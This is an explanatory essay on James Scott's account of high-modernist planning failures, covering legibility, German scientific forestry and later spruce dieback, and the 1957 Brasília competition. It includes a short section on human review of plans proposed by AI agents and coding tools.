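# High-modernist planning failures and what plan summaries leave out

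## What are high-modernist planning and legibility?

High-modernist planning is the redesign of nature or society by people who are very confident that experts can do it from scientific principles, usually with state power behind them. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), applied the term to projects including Germany's planted forests, the new capital at Brasília, Soviet collective farms and Tanzania's planned villages. His related term, legibility, is the degree to which an official at a distance can read, count and compare a place or a population. Many of the schemes failed the people they were supposed to help, and a few ended in famine. Scott put much of the blame on planners ignoring or suppressing practical knowledge. But the people who approve a plan seldom study the place, and often read only a document, drawing or summary instead of studying the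 whole plan. The missing knowledge may have been left out of what they read.

### Land as villagers hold it and as the state records it

Scott shows how hard it is to fit customary landholding onto an official map by describing a hypothetical village, based on his fieldwork and published studies in Southeast Asia. Families have the right to use plots of cropland during the main growing season. Every seven years the village redistributes the plots according to each family's size and its number of able-bodied adults. After the main harvest the fields become common land, where any family may glean or graze its animals. A tree belongs to the family that planted it, but fallen fruit belongs to whoever gathers it. When the tree comes down, the family keeps the trunk, the immediate neighbours get the branches, and any poorer villager may take the leaves and twigs. In a famine the village stops feeding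 women who have married in but have not yet borne children, and expects them to go back where they came from. Scott includes this rule to keep readers from romanticizing the arrangement.

The official counterpart is the cadastral map, a survey of landholdings that a state draws up in order to tax them. Surveyors plot the boundaries of each parcel, number it, and link the number in a register to the owner, who owes the tax. The map leaves the inside of the parcel blank, so an assessor cannot learn from it that a wheat field also yields bedding straw, rabbits and mushrooms, or who may graze a cow there after the harvest. The customers for such maps were outsiders and absentees, since villagers already knew who held the meadow by the river. In 1607 the English surveyor John Norden sold maps to the aristocracy by promising that "the lord sitting in his chayre, may see what he hath".

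Before the land reform of the statesman Petr Stolypin, a household in the prerevolutionary Russian villages of Novoselok and Khotynitsa might work ten to fifteen separate strips of land, which spread its risks across every soil and microclimate. The system looked chaotic to surveyors but was simple to run. Villagers adjusted the strips by moving small stakes along one side of a field, and they divided irregular fields by yield instead of area. Under the reform, officials consolidated the strips into seventeen independent farmsteads in Novoselok, and into ten farmsteads and seventy-eight farms in Khotynitsa. Both villages now looked orderly on a map. In much of the country the reform went less well, and some peasants registered a consolidation on paper but kept farming their old strips. When the tsarist government requisitioned grain and draught animals in the First World War, it didn't know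 what a reasonable levy would be, and it ruined some farmers while others hoarded.

### Scott's terms

Legibility depends on who is reading. The strips of Khotynitsa were perfectly legible to the people who ploughed them, but the new title deeds and land offices were not. As Scott puts it, "What was simplifying to an official was mystifying to most cultivators." He mostly uses the word for how well officials at the centre can see a population they want to tax, conscript and keep from rebelling. The same information helps a state provide welfare, since it cannot vaccinate citizens it cannot find. It can also be used for murder, as in May 1941, when the statistics office of occupied Amsterdam produced a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews. The occupiers used the map, along with lists of residents, to round up the city's Jewish population.

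A simplification describes a complex thing by the few features that serve the describer's purpose. According to Scott, state simplifications consist of written facts that interest officials. These facts are fixed at one moment, added up across many cases, and standardized so that the totals make sense. An office first chooses a unit, such as a size class of tree or a freehold plot, then assigns every item to a class and counts. The results can be sophisticated and can show patterns that no resident could see, such as how tuberculosis varies with income and district. But they leave out differences within a class, so all soil in one soil class is treated as the same.

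Scott argues that a map's lack of detail is a fault only if the map's function requires the missing detail. By that standard, a tax map that leaves out mushrooms is a good tax map, but it becomes a bad map when somebody uses it to reorganize how people farm.

Scott defines high modernism as a "muscle-bound" version of the belief in scientific and technical progress that grew up with industrialization in Western Europe and North America from roughly 1830 to the First World War. Its adherents expected to use scientific laws to expand production, master nature and design society rationally. Scott insists that this was a faith and not science, because it borrowed the prestige of science without the scepticism. Its adherents also thought an efficient farm or city was one that looked regular from above. High modernism had no fixed politics, and Scott's list of its leading figures includes the architect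 Le Corbusier, the New York builder Robert Moses, Lenin, the Shah of Iran and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania.

High modernists undervalued what Scott calls metis, a Greek word for the cunning of Odysseus, which he extends to practical knowledge gained by long experience of a particular place or craft. His clearest example is the harbour pilot. Near a major port, a captain who can cross an ocean hands over the ship to someone who knows the port's tides, its shifting sandbars and unmarked reefs, and the winds off its headlands. Much of this knowledge would be useless in another harbour, but captains, harbourmasters and marine insurers all agree that it should prevail in the pilot's own. People acquire metis by practice, and Scott thinks it is hard to learn from books.

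### When simplification becomes disaster

Most states simplify and most of them do not produce catastrophes. Scott argues that a full-fledged disaster requires four conditions together:

- an administrative ordering of nature and society, through simplifications such as the cadastral map;
- a high-modernist ideology;
- an authoritarian state that is willing and able to use coercion to carry out the design;
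- a civil society too weak to resist.

The first condition provides the capacity for social engineering, the second provides the desire, the third provides the determination, and the fourth leaves "leveled social terrain" to build on. Later in the book, Scott counts only three conditions because he combines the administrative ordering with the ideology. In both versions, the simplified plan is only part of the cause. Scott also acknowledges that high-modernist ideas could lead to useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens.

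Scott objects to planning that leaves no room for local knowledge, not to all planning or even all high modernism. Public health programmes, social security and universal schooling all owe something to state simplification, and he credits the first land reforms in Bolshevik Russia and revolutionary China with enfranchising millions of people who had lived in virtual serfdom. Nor does he argue for unregulated markets, as the economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman did. Large firms standardize too, although "for capitalists, simplification must pay". He describes poultry companies that dictate the building, the feed and the timetable to their contract farmers so that one specialist can inspect a hundred farms.

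The poultry contract changes the farm to fit the checklist, and Scott thinks that states do the same on a larger scale. A cadastral map can create the system of ownership it describes, because courts and police act on its categories. Under the British permanent settlement in India, those who paid the land tax became full owners of the land, with new rights to sell and bequeath it, and millions of cultivators and labourers lost their customary access. Even a crude measure can have this effect. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which were a good proxy for size and could be counted without going inside. Peasants responded by building with as few openings as possible, and the damage to rural health lasted for more than a century. Scott attributes this power to the people who use a map, not to the map itself, and the Russian peasants' paper consolidations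 show its limits.

Scott uses the work-to-rule strike to explain why the plans failed even when they were backed by force. In such a strike, employees follow every regulation exactly and do nothing else, and work slows drastically. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the equipment manufacturer, workers went back to the inefficient procedures the engineers had specified and dropped the quicker ones they had devised on the job. Scott concludes that formal order is "parasitic on informal processes" which it cannot create or maintain by itself. The rules for a planned city or a collective farm were likewise not enough to run one.

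Caterpillar's rules were just as incomplete on an ordinary day as during the strike, but the factory ran because its workers filled the gaps. The strike therefore doesn't show that an incomplete plan is bound to fail. Scott claims only that a scheme fails to the degree that it makes no allowance for informal practice or suppresses it. Every plan leaves things out, so an omission matters most where carrying out the plan also removes the practice, or the people who knew how to make up for the gap.

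### Place, plan and plan description

The place, the plan and the plan description are easy to confuse. The place is the village with its soils, people and habits. The plan is the full set of changes that somebody intends to make to it, including which household gets which field. The plan description is the document, drawing or summary that an approver, the person or body with the power to accept or reject the plan, uses to judge it. Scott comes close to this distinction when he discusses scale models of cities. Patron and planner look down on the model as if from a helicopter, a view that hardly anyone in the finished city will ever have, and he believes that they judge it for its sculptural qualities and visual order. A planner might know things about drainage or street trade that the model cannot show, but if the planner never learned about the street trade, improving the model would not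 help.

Knowledge can be missing from a decision in three ways. It is *unknown* when nobody had it. Scott thinks this was true of much that went wrong in the grandest schemes. Planners could guess at the immediate consequences of their moves, but no one could calculate the second- and third-order consequences or the interaction effects, which parts of a system produce only in combination. Knowledge is *unwritten* when somebody had it but the plan description omitted it, even if another document included it. It is *unheeded* when somebody stated it but those in charge ignored it. Scott describes agricultural scientists who dismissed farmers' tested practices and sayings because no controlled experiment supported them.

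Whether knowledge counts as unheeded or unwritten depends on whose decision is being examined. Scott writes that the minor products of a wheat field were "not so much unknown as ignored", since they would have complicated the tax formula. The surveyor left them off the map, so they count as unwritten for an official who later worked from it. The same distinctions matter for the forests, Brasília and the collective farms because the remedies differ. A fuller description can supply what was unwritten but not what nobody knew, and it does little for an approver who has already decided not to listen.

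### Plans that AI systems propose

Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed the same arrangement. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, contrasted two designs that both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An "agent" then carries the action out, whereas a "tool" summarizes the calculation "in a user-friendly manner", with the likely outcomes and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Karnofsky thought the tool far safer. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a post for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discussed Bostrom's idea that an AI which executes commands might first preview what it is going to do. Grace argued that the future is large and complicated compared with a human brain or a short conversation,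 so the AI "would need to summarize a lot", and the person would probably notice a subtle but ruinous detail only if the AI pointed it out. To do that, the AI would already have to suspect that the person might object. An AI that was wrong about the person's values, and did not know how it was wrong, could give an honest preview that helped very little.

Software developers now work this way every day. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a plan mode, in which the agent explores the existing code and drafts a plan that a developer can revise or approve before the work starts. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about it for *WAYPOINT*. Six of them skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect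 the result. Here the plan and its description are the same document, but a developer who stops reading after a page is in effect relying on a summary. Some important constraints were not in the document at all. One plan overlooked a network constraint, recorded deep in another team's wiki, that made the proposed design impossible, and another participant spoke of constraints that existed only "in someone's head". Ten interviews with people recruited through the researchers' own professional networks cannot establish how common any of this is. Felder and colleagues also cite a deployed system whose engineers approved 82% of the plans it generated, but they note that approval alone does not establish how carefully anyone read them.

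## What did scientific forestry leave out, and is that why its forests failed?

The first case in Scott's *Seeing Like a State* is scientific forestry, which officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800. These officials had better figures than most of the planners Scott criticizes, and the forests they planted grew very well for a generation. Scott argues that the forests then declined because of what the foresters' tables omitted. There is only weak evidence for a general decline in yields, but much stronger evidence that spruce forests are vulnerable to drought, storms and beetles.

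### From counting trees to planting them

Scientific forestry was a branch of cameral science, the attempt to run a kingdom's finances on systematic principles. The crown wanted a steady income from timber. Under the older method, foresters divided a forest into as many plots as the trees took years to mature, and felled one plot a year. The method assumed that equal plots gave equal yields, but the maps were poor and the most valuable trees were unevenly spread, so nobody could forecast the revenue well. By the late eighteenth century officials also feared a shortage of wood. Felling had degraded many old forests of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden, and governments sponsored competitions to design stoves that burned less wood.

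Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more exact count. He surveyed a sample plot, chosen to be typical of the forest, and trained assistants to sort trees into five size classes, each with its own colour of nail. The assistants walked abreast through the plot and marked every tree with a nail of the right colour. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so if they took 500 red nails into the plot and brought back 380, the plot held 120 trees of the red class. Foresters could then scale the count up to the whole forest and use prices to estimate its revenue.

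To convert a count of trees into a volume of wood, mathematicians calculated how much saleable timber a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each class contained. They started from the formula for the volume of a cone and checked their answers against real trees. The results went into tables organized by tree size and age, under specified conditions of normal growth. With these tables and some field tests, a forester could closely estimate how much wood a forest held, how fast it was growing and what it would yield.

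Up to this point the foresters had only described the forest, which Scott thinks they did impressively. They then began creating forests to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. The uniform forest was easier to run. Crews with little training could follow written rules, and merchants received logs of similar size. Foresters could vary the fertilizer or the weeding and compare the results, because most other things stayed constant. In time they treated neatness as the sign of good management, and a forest guard whose section looked untidy could get in trouble.

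The foresters' main tree was the Norway spruce, a hardy, fast-growing conifer with valuable wood. At first they saw it as a way to restore overused mixed forests, but the first crop was so profitable that few tried to go back to mixtures. About three-quarters of the species in the old forests had been broadleaved, while spruce or Scots pine dominated the new ones. The plan never fully succeeded because storms, fires and insects broke up the rows, and villagers kept grazing animals and taking firewood. Even so, most European and American forestry schools were teaching a German-style curriculum by the end of the nineteenth century.

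### What the tables left out

The tables covered only commercial wood. Villagers used leaves for fodder and thatch, branches for fences and hop poles, bark for tanning and medicine, and sap for resin. Scott quotes a seventeenth-century encyclopedia that recommends elm for water pumps, coffins and hatmakers' blocks, and its leaves for feeding cattle and healing cuts. People also hunted, pastured animals and made charcoal in the forest. The spruce plantations took most of this away during the first crop, while the timber was growing at its best, and Scott calls the loss a disaster for the peasants.

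The tables also omitted the plants, fungi, insects and birds that had no price, along with dead wood and the soil itself. Scott argues that the timber depended on them. Fallen branches and rotting trunks help to build soil, but foresters hauled them away to keep the ground clear. In his account, the first spruce crop grew so well largely because it used up fertility that the old mixed forest had accumulated, and growth dropped once that was gone. Storms also flattened uniform stands more easily, and pests that specialize in spruce had an enormous supply of food. Foresters later tried to replace some of what they had removed, while still planting a single species of conifer. They put up nest boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees and introduced ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after.

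If Scott is right about the soil, measuring the first crop would not have exposed the problem. A spruce crop could take eighty years to mature, and throughout that time the trees would have grown as well as the tables predicted, or better.

### Did the second crop grow worse?

Scott's account of the decline relies on the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote that pure spruce commonly dropped by one or two site classes (foresters' grades of land productivity) within two or three generations. Plochmann put the loss at 20 to 30 percent of production and blamed a breakdown in nutrient cycling, though he warned that this explanation was simplified.

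Scott adds, without giving a date, that a new word, *Waldsterben* (forest death), entered German to describe the worst cases. The word became famous in the early 1980s, when Germans used it for damage they attributed to acid rain and other air pollution, so its popularity is poor evidence that spruce monoculture had exhausted the soil.

A year after Scott's book appeared, the American forest scientist Robert Powers reached a very different conclusion about the yields in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests* (1999). He accepts that second crops of spruce grew worse on some sites in Central Europe, but reports that later investigators found this "spruce sickness" mainly on poorly drained lowland with heavy clay. The broadleaved trees of the old forest had left root channels that drained the clay. As the channels gradually plugged, the ground became waterlogged in the wet season,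 so the spruce rooted only near the surface and dried out in the next drought. On better-drained land, the sickness either did not appear or affected only soil that earlier users had degraded. Powers calls the problem off-site planting, meaning foresters had planted spruce in the wrong places.

He also cites a 1975 review by Earl Stone, who found that where foresters had kept detailed records, the second crop had generally grown faster than the first. Stone traced the real declines to differences in the soil that predated the plantations, to farming between crops, and to decades of people gathering litter from the forest floor. Litter gathering was one of the customary uses that the tables ignored, so an official who had respected every village custom might have harmed the soil more.

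Powers was defending plantations, which he considered the best hope of meeting the world's demand for wood, but his explanation partly agrees with Scott's. In both, the first spruce crop benefited from fertility or drainage that the old forest had left in the ground and that no table of tree sizes recorded. Powers and Scott disagree about how much land was affected and whether the remedy is a mixed forest or a better choice of site.

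The forester Julian Evans reviewed the worldwide evidence for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. According to FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, the first serious sign of a decline in Germany appeared in the 1920s, but later research did not confirm an extensive problem. Trees in Europe now generally grow faster than they did fifty years ago. Evans lists more carbon dioxide in the air, nitrogen in the rain, better planting stock and an end to litter raking as likely reasons. This faster growth makes a general loss of 20 to 30 percent hard to believe, although it could conceal some soil damage from repeated spruce crops.

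Data on yields over successive crops are thin. Foresters seldom keep records from one crop to the next, and Evans found only four major studies. Most researchers began measuring because somebody already suspected a problem, which biases the older literature towards bad sites. Evans's own first impression of Swaziland was misleading. In 1975 he thought that the second crop of pine had generally declined, but by 1978, with more than a hundred matched plots, he found few significant drops. On the main soils, the third crop later held 11 percent more wood than the second. This was an intensively managed monoculture grown without fertilizer, although some of the later trees were probably of better stock.

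Some plantations elsewhere did decline badly. In South Australia, foresters planted radiata pine, a foreign species, on former scrubland from about 1920. When Andrew Keeves compared the first two crops on sandy soils in 1966, he found that most of the mapped land had dropped by at least one yield class. Powers puts the fall in annual growth at 30 to 60 percent, and FAO gives an average of 30 percent. Researchers traced the decline to the burning of branches and other debris after the harvest, which let in weeds, dried out the soil and reduced the nitrogen available to the trees. Many people had feared that the pine itself was poisoning the soil. Foresters were able to keep growing monocultures, but they stopped wasting the debris, controlled the weeds and used better seedlings, and the second and third crops came to outgrow the first.

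China has about six million hectares of Chinese fir, mostly in pure stands that growers harvest young for small poles. Yields reportedly fell about 10 percent from the first crop to the second, and up to 40 percent more by the third. Chinese researchers concluded that the fir was not the cause and pointed to burning, erosion and lost nutrients. Evans adds that growers often remove whole trees, sometimes even the roots. In a Louisiana trial that Powers describes, foresters ploughed the ground before planting the first pines and got a larger crop. They replanted the same species without ploughing again, and after ten years the second crop held 38 to 56 percent less wood than the first had at that age. The machinery appears to have left a hard layer that roots could not easily penetrate.

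These cases support part of Scott's argument. Treatments that helped one crop, or at least made replanting easier, harmed the next crop by damaging the soil, and a forester who counted only timber would have noticed a generation late. But the damage came from how people treated the ground between crops, and none of the cases shows that planting a single species was enough to cause it.

### Drought, storms and beetles since 2018

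Germany still assesses its forests by measuring samples of trees, much as Beckmann did. For the latest national inventory, about a hundred teams measured more than 520,000 trees at almost 80,000 points. Riedel (2024) reports in *Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory* that the volume of standing spruce fell by 220 million cubic metres, or 18.2 percent, between 2017 and 2022. He attributes the loss to drought and to the bark beetles that infested the forests from 2018. Between 2012 and 2022, spruce disappeared from 460,000 hectares, and pine replaced it as Germany's most common tree. Spruce declined especially sharply in low mountain ranges such as the Harz, the Sauerland and the Thuringian Forest. Over the same ten years, the volume of beech grew by 46.5 million cubic metres and that of oak by 48.1 million.

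These losses are a problem for Powers's broader defence of plantations. In 1999 he argued that simplified forests were not more prone to pests, because insect damage was not common in intensively managed plantations. He described one serious outbreak, in which a wood wasp had destroyed about 12 percent of the marketable timber in a large Australian pine plantation by 1972. He blamed drought and overcrowding, since trees under stress attract insects, and recommended careful thinning. The German outbreak also followed drought, which is consistent with his explanation of how outbreaks start, but it fits less well with his confidence that good management can keep the risk low, at least where the weather itself causes the stress.

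Climate, site and monoculture could each account for part of the loss. The case for climate rests partly on timing. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) used satellite data to compare losses since 2018 with those from 1985 to 2017. TUM's *Unprecedented biomass loss in Europe's forests since 2018* (2026) reports a 46 percent increase in the biomass lost each year per hectare of forest. The European Space Agency's account of the same study, *Record forest biomass loss across Europe*, gives the increase as 46 percent per hectare of *disturbed* forest, which would mean that each damaged hectare lost more wood, not necessarily that the damage had spread. Forest management, mainly felling, caused 82 percent of all losses from 1985 to 2023, but harvests rose only moderately. The share caused by storms, insects and fires rose from 17 to 23 percent, and the researchers attribute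 most of the sharp rise in losses since 2018 to climate change. A simulation study in *Science*, *Climate change will increase forest disturbances in Europe throughout the 21st century* (2026), also concludes that a warming climate amplifies fires, insect outbreaks and storm damage.

Drought alone does not explain why spruce lost so much more than other trees. Oeko-Institut's *Earlier estimation of developments in the CO2 storage capacity of forests* names the loss of spruce as the main reason Germany's forests became a source of carbon dioxide between 2017 and 2022, while broadleaved stands continued to absorb carbon. Norway spruce is naturally suited to cool, moist places, and the heavy losses in the lower mountains suggest that much of it was growing where it could not withstand hot, dry summers. Riedel's totals do not separate planted spruce from spruce that would have grown there anyway,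 so they cannot be used to work out how much of the loss came from planting spruce in unsuitable places.

The effect of monoculture is the hardest to isolate. The inventory classes 75 percent of the spruce forest area as mixed. Pine forests are less mixed, at 61 percent, yet the volume of pine rose by 23.6 million cubic metres between 2012 and 2022. Species choice evidently mattered a great deal. Large, unbroken areas of spruce may well have helped the beetles to spread, as Scott's account would suggest. Researchers could measure that effect only by following pure and mixed spruce stands on similar land through the same drought, a comparison that national totals don't provide.

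The carbon figures have changed since the inventory came out. In 2024 Riedel wrote that the soil had not made up for the carbon lost from trees. The Thünen Institute's *The soil temporarily replaces trees as a carbon sink* (2026) presents new modelling, which indicates that the soil made up for almost all of the loss in the first years of damage, as it took in part of the carbon from decomposing roots, needles and branches. The institute expects this effect to fade within a few years and is waiting for reliable measurements from the next soil survey. In 2025 the forests took up almost 20 million tonnes more carbon dioxide than they released, according to federal environment agency figures in Clean Energy Wire's *German forests back as carbon sink*. The environment minister warned that this recovery depended heavily on the weather.

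The trees had not recovered. Clean Energy Wire's *Condition of German forests stabilising but still reeling from 2018-2020 droughts* reports that only about 20 percent of trees counted as healthy in the 2025 national survey, and about 35 percent had lost a substantial part of their leaves or needles. The summer of 2026 was the hottest on record in the southwestern state of Baden-Württemberg. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Verschnaufpause vorbei* (2026) reports that the state's surveyors examined 7,626 trees and found that the average loss of leaves or needles had risen by 2.3 percentage points to 28.7 percent, close to the 2020 record. Beech did worst, with a rise of 7.2 points to 34.9 percent, while spruce hardly changed. The survey ended in mid-August, so it missed any later damage from the extreme weather, which lasted until early October.

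Other regions also had a bad year. *Wald in der Rhein-Main-Ebene* (Paar and Klinck 2026) reports that average crown thinning among older trees in the Rhine-Main plain rose from 30 percent in 2018 to 44 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. *NRW-Zustandsbericht 2026* (Berger 2026) reports that beech and oak suffered especially in North Rhine-Westphalia. These results make it hard to treat broadleaved forest as a safe alternative to spruce.

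That same November, an alliance of forestry and environmental organizations assessed native broadleaved trees more favourably. In *Waldökosystembericht 2026 der Wald-Allianz*, Ibisch, Welle and colleagues (2026) used satellite and other remote-sensing data from 2017 to 2026. They found native broadleaved forests relatively resilient and generally better adapted than the non-native species the forestry industry favours, such as Douglas fir, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to “future-proof” its increasingly fragile forests* (2026). The alliance campaigns for a different kind of forestry, but its findings do not necessarily contradict the state surveys. It looked at a whole decade, whereas the surveyors recorded crown condition in one exceptionally hot summer. A beech that sheds its leaves early may grow new ones in spring, and many of the most vulnerable spruces had already died and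 were no longer counted.

### How a land value conceals the loss

Suppose that Plochmann's estimate was correct and that foresters knew it in advance. They might still have chosen spruce if they judged the plan by its financial value. In 1849 the German forester Martin Faustmann published a formula for the value of forest land, which adds up the income from all future harvests after discounting each one for the time until it arrives. With equal harvests and no costs, the formula is:

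V = H / ((1 + r)^T − 1)

Here V is the present value of the land, H is the income from one harvest, r is the annual interest rate and T is the number of years between harvests. If a forest yields €100,000 every 80 years and the interest rate is 3 percent, the first harvest is worth about €9,398 today, because money invested at that rate grows more than tenfold in 80 years. All later harvests together add only about €975, so the land is worth about €10,373.

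If every harvest from the second onwards falls permanently by 25 percent, the middle of Plochmann's range, the loss applies only to the €975 that those harvests contribute. The value of the land drops by about €244, to €10,129, a fall of about 2.35 percent (0.25 × 1.03^−80). Spruce would still be worth more than a mixed forest with constant yields as long as its first harvest was worth about 2.4 percent more. An official who saw only the two land values would have no reason to suspect that one of the forests would permanently lose a quarter of its output.

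The result depends on the interest rate. At 1 percent the same loss lowers the value by about 11 percent, and at 5 percent by only half a percent. Planting costs would make the percentage larger, since they reduce the value of the land without reducing the loss. The example doesn't explain why officials chose spruce, which they had begun planting before Faustmann published. Scott reports that the early forest scientists aimed for the greatest possible *constant* volume of wood. A forecast fall of 25 percent would have been obvious when judged by that aim.

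### Who knew, and when?

Some foresters objected to pure conifer stands long before the recent dieback. Karl Gayer, a professor of forestry in Munich, argued for mixed forests in *Der gemischte Wald* (The Mixed Forest) in 1886. Powers cites works from as early as 1868 for the belief that conifer monocultures degrade the soil. By then foresters had been planting spruce for decades, and the first serious evidence of lower yields came half a century later.

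Much of what happened in the soil was unknown when the first spruce plantations went in. The research that Powers cites on blocked root channels dates from 1939 and later, and scientists still do not fully understand how fungi, insects and plants together maintain a forest soil. The early foresters could not have included these unknown processes in their yield tables, nor could they have planned for the climate of 2018.

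Everyone in the area knew how villagers used the forest, including the officials who pursued people for taking wood. But the tables left these uses out, so people who judged the forest from an office didn't see them, and the foresters on the spot ignored them. Including them would have shown that the plan took a good deal from the peasants, but it would not have helped anyone predict the trouble with the second crop.

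The later planters, at least, did not heed the dangers of relying so heavily on spruce. Riedel notes that the area of conifers between about 20 and 60 years old shrank significantly between the two inventories, probably because of bark beetles. Those stands date from the 1960s or later, some eighty years after Gayer's book. The planters may have judged that quick, valuable timber was worth the risk, and the land-value example shows how reasonable that could look on paper.

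## What did the plan for Brasília leave out?

Brasília, which became the capital of Brazil in 1960, is Scott's chief example of a high-modernist city. Its plan is easier to examine than the foresters' because a single jury chose it, in March 1957, based on a short text and some sketches. The competition rules, the text and the jury's comments survive, so we can compare what the jurors read with what happened afterwards.

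### The 1957 competition

President Juscelino Kubitschek wanted to move the capital from Rio de Janeiro to the thinly populated Central Plateau before his term ended in 1961. He first intended the architect Oscar Niemeyer to design the whole city. Niemeyer took on the main buildings but suggested a competition for the layout, according to Tavares (2010) in *The Competition for Brasilia's Pilot Plan*.

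The competition rules appear in Costa's *Relatório do Plano Piloto de Brasília* (2018), a reissue of the competition documents by Brazil's heritage institute. Novacap, the state company in charge of building the city, required only a basic layout at a scale of 1:25,000, showing the main sectors and roads, and a report to justify it. Entrants could also submit a land-use scheme for the whole Federal District, estimates of water, power and transport, a timetable for building in stages, and provision for jobs. The rules gave no population figure. As Schlee notes in *Brasilia 50 años. Lo local y lo global*, Niemeyer supplied a ceiling of 500,000 only when entrants asked.

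Novacap offered entrants maps of drainage, geology, soils and existing land use, contour maps of the likely urban area, and a detailed report on climate and groundwater. None of these materials covered the people who would build the city or move to it, although Niemeyer later told entrants to expect about 30 percent of ministry staff to transfer.

Novacap received 26 entries. Tavares counts 62 registered teams, and Schlee counts 66. The architect and planner Lúcio Costa, who won, submitted his entry ten minutes before the deadline. Freitas (2007) describes it in *A invenção*, a newspaper supplement for the competition's fiftieth anniversary, as five stiff cards. Four held 17 typed pages and small ink sketches, and the fifth showed the whole city in ink and coloured pencil. Costa began by apologizing for the brevity. He argued that this much was enough to show a sound idea and would make an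 unsound one easier for the jury to reject.

Costa based his plan on two axes that crossed at a right angle. He put the government buildings along one axis and curved the other to fit the land. The curved axis was a motorway without crossings, and most of the housing stood beside it in superblocks, large green squares of apartment buildings. Costa submitted both required items, and the rules allowed him to leave out the rest, although *Total Urban Design* attributes the controversy over his victory to his failure to meet the competition's criteria.

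The jury took five days. It considered Costa's plan the only one fit for an administrative capital and found its elements easy to grasp. The jurors also praised its brevity. They thought many other entries were overdeveloped, whereas Costa's explained all they needed to know at that stage and omitted "everything that is without purpose". They briefly criticised the plan for leaving too much unassigned land between the government centre and the lake, putting no housing on the peninsulas, and not specifying the regional roads, especially those to possible satellite towns. They expected such towns to absorb growth after twenty years. The jurors had noticed what later critics would call the plan's greatest omission, but they regarded it as a detail to settle later.

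Accounts differ on how the jury reacted at first. Flávio de Aquino, Niemeyer's assistant, remembered that the rough sketches disappointed everyone until the British planner William Holford studied the text and called it the century's greatest contribution to urban planning. When a reporter asked Niemeyer about parts of this story fifty years later, he denied them.

Paulo Antunes Ribeiro, who represented the Institute of Architects of Brazil on the jury, refused to sign its decision. Freitas attributes his refusal to the speed of the choice, while Tavares and Schlee describe a wider disagreement with how the jury chose. Antunes wanted the seven finalists and three other teams to draw up the definitive plan together. Niemeyer thought the institute was simply against Brasília, and Costa's daughter, Maria Elisa Costa, said that a joint plan would have made it impossible to move the capital in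 three years. She may have been right, but her argument is about Kubitschek's deadline, not the merits of the plan. Heuzé (1986), in *Émergence d'une capitale, Brasilia*, reports a consensus among Brazilian architects that Costa won mainly because only his plan could be finished in time, although the jurors wrote that it would take ten years.

Several losing entries contained much more than the winning plan. The Roberto brothers, who shared third place, submitted a detailed demographic study and designed the city as seven separate cells. The jury commended their work on regional development and on economic and administrative problems. Henrique Mindlin and Giancarlo Palanti, who shared fifth place, proposed legal instruments to control land use across the region. Joaquim Guedes's team began its design with the route of an underground railway. Heuzé reports that the jury rejected a scheme based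 on a metro because it considered the metro an outdated remedy for cities like London and Paris. By 1985, a metro was among the planned additions to Brasília.

More detail did not always make an entry more realistic. Rino Levi's team, which tied with the Robertos, wanted to house people in buildings 300 metres high and 400 metres long. Costa was also not the only entrant to keep his proposal short. Tavares describes others who submitted little more than a text and a few maps.

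### The builders and the satellite towns

The workers who built Brasília, many of them poor migrants, needed somewhere to live during construction. In 1955 the engineer Francisco Saturnino de Brito Filho, working for the commission that chose the site, predicted that shantytowns would appear and recommended demolishing them once the workers had better homes. Costa wrote that shantytowns must not take root on the city's edges and that Novacap should provide decent, economical housing for the whole population. But he did not mention the building workers, estimate how many there would be or show where they would live.

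Maria Elisa Costa told Freitas that none of the entries had considered people on low incomes, because everyone expected Brazil to become less unequal. Tavares found an exception in the entry by Carlos Cascaldi, João Vilanova Artigas and their colleagues, which shared fifth place and particularly emphasised social housing for the city's builders. The problem had therefore been raised in an official report and again in an entry that the jury rewarded, but the winning plan did not mention it.

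It became urgent within fifteen months. In June 1958, migrants who had settled without permission near the main construction town demonstrated for the right to stay. After clashes and negotiations, Novacap moved about 4,000 of them in ten days to Taguatinga, well outside the planned city. Taguatinga was the first satellite town, and officials used it as a model, moving people from other shantytowns to similar places with long rows of small plots, neglected open spaces and very poor services. Novacap's magazine presented Taguatinga as a project brought forward to help families fleeing a drought, and did not mention the demonstration.

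The anthropologist James Holston, who did fieldwork in Brasília in the early 1980s, disagreed with that official account. In *The Modernist City* (1989), he argued that the government had recruited workers to build the capital without intending them to live there, and that they won their place in it by rebelling. He also argued that neither Costa nor Novacap had foreseen the satellite towns. Scott follows him on this, but the archives support only part of it. A 1948 government study had already recommended two or three satellite towns, 30 to 60 kilometres from the centre. Two days after the competition result, Holford wrote to Novacap about how such towns could work, and said the jury had picked out other entrants' ideas on rural planning for the company to study. Novacap commissioned plans for food supply, hospitals and schools in 1957–59, and surrounded the core with a protected zone where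 nobody was supposed to build.

*Concurso para o Plano Piloto de Brasília, 1927-1957* (Tavares, 2024) traces more than five decades of earlier official work on moving the capital, including an American firm's survey of five possible sites for a city of 500,000. But nobody combined the studies into a single regional plan. The food and hospital plans did not at first use the term "satellite towns", and the planners imagined farming communities that would supply the capital rather than suburbs for its workforce.

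The winning entry contained nothing about what would happen between the first day of construction and the day the core was full, although everyone involved knew the idea of a satellite town. Costa explained in the 1970s that the core was supposed to fill up first, to between 500,000 and 700,000 people, and that planners would then lay out satellite towns as it approached the limit. The planners got the order wrong, as the satellite town of Taguatinga was almost two years old when the capital opened.

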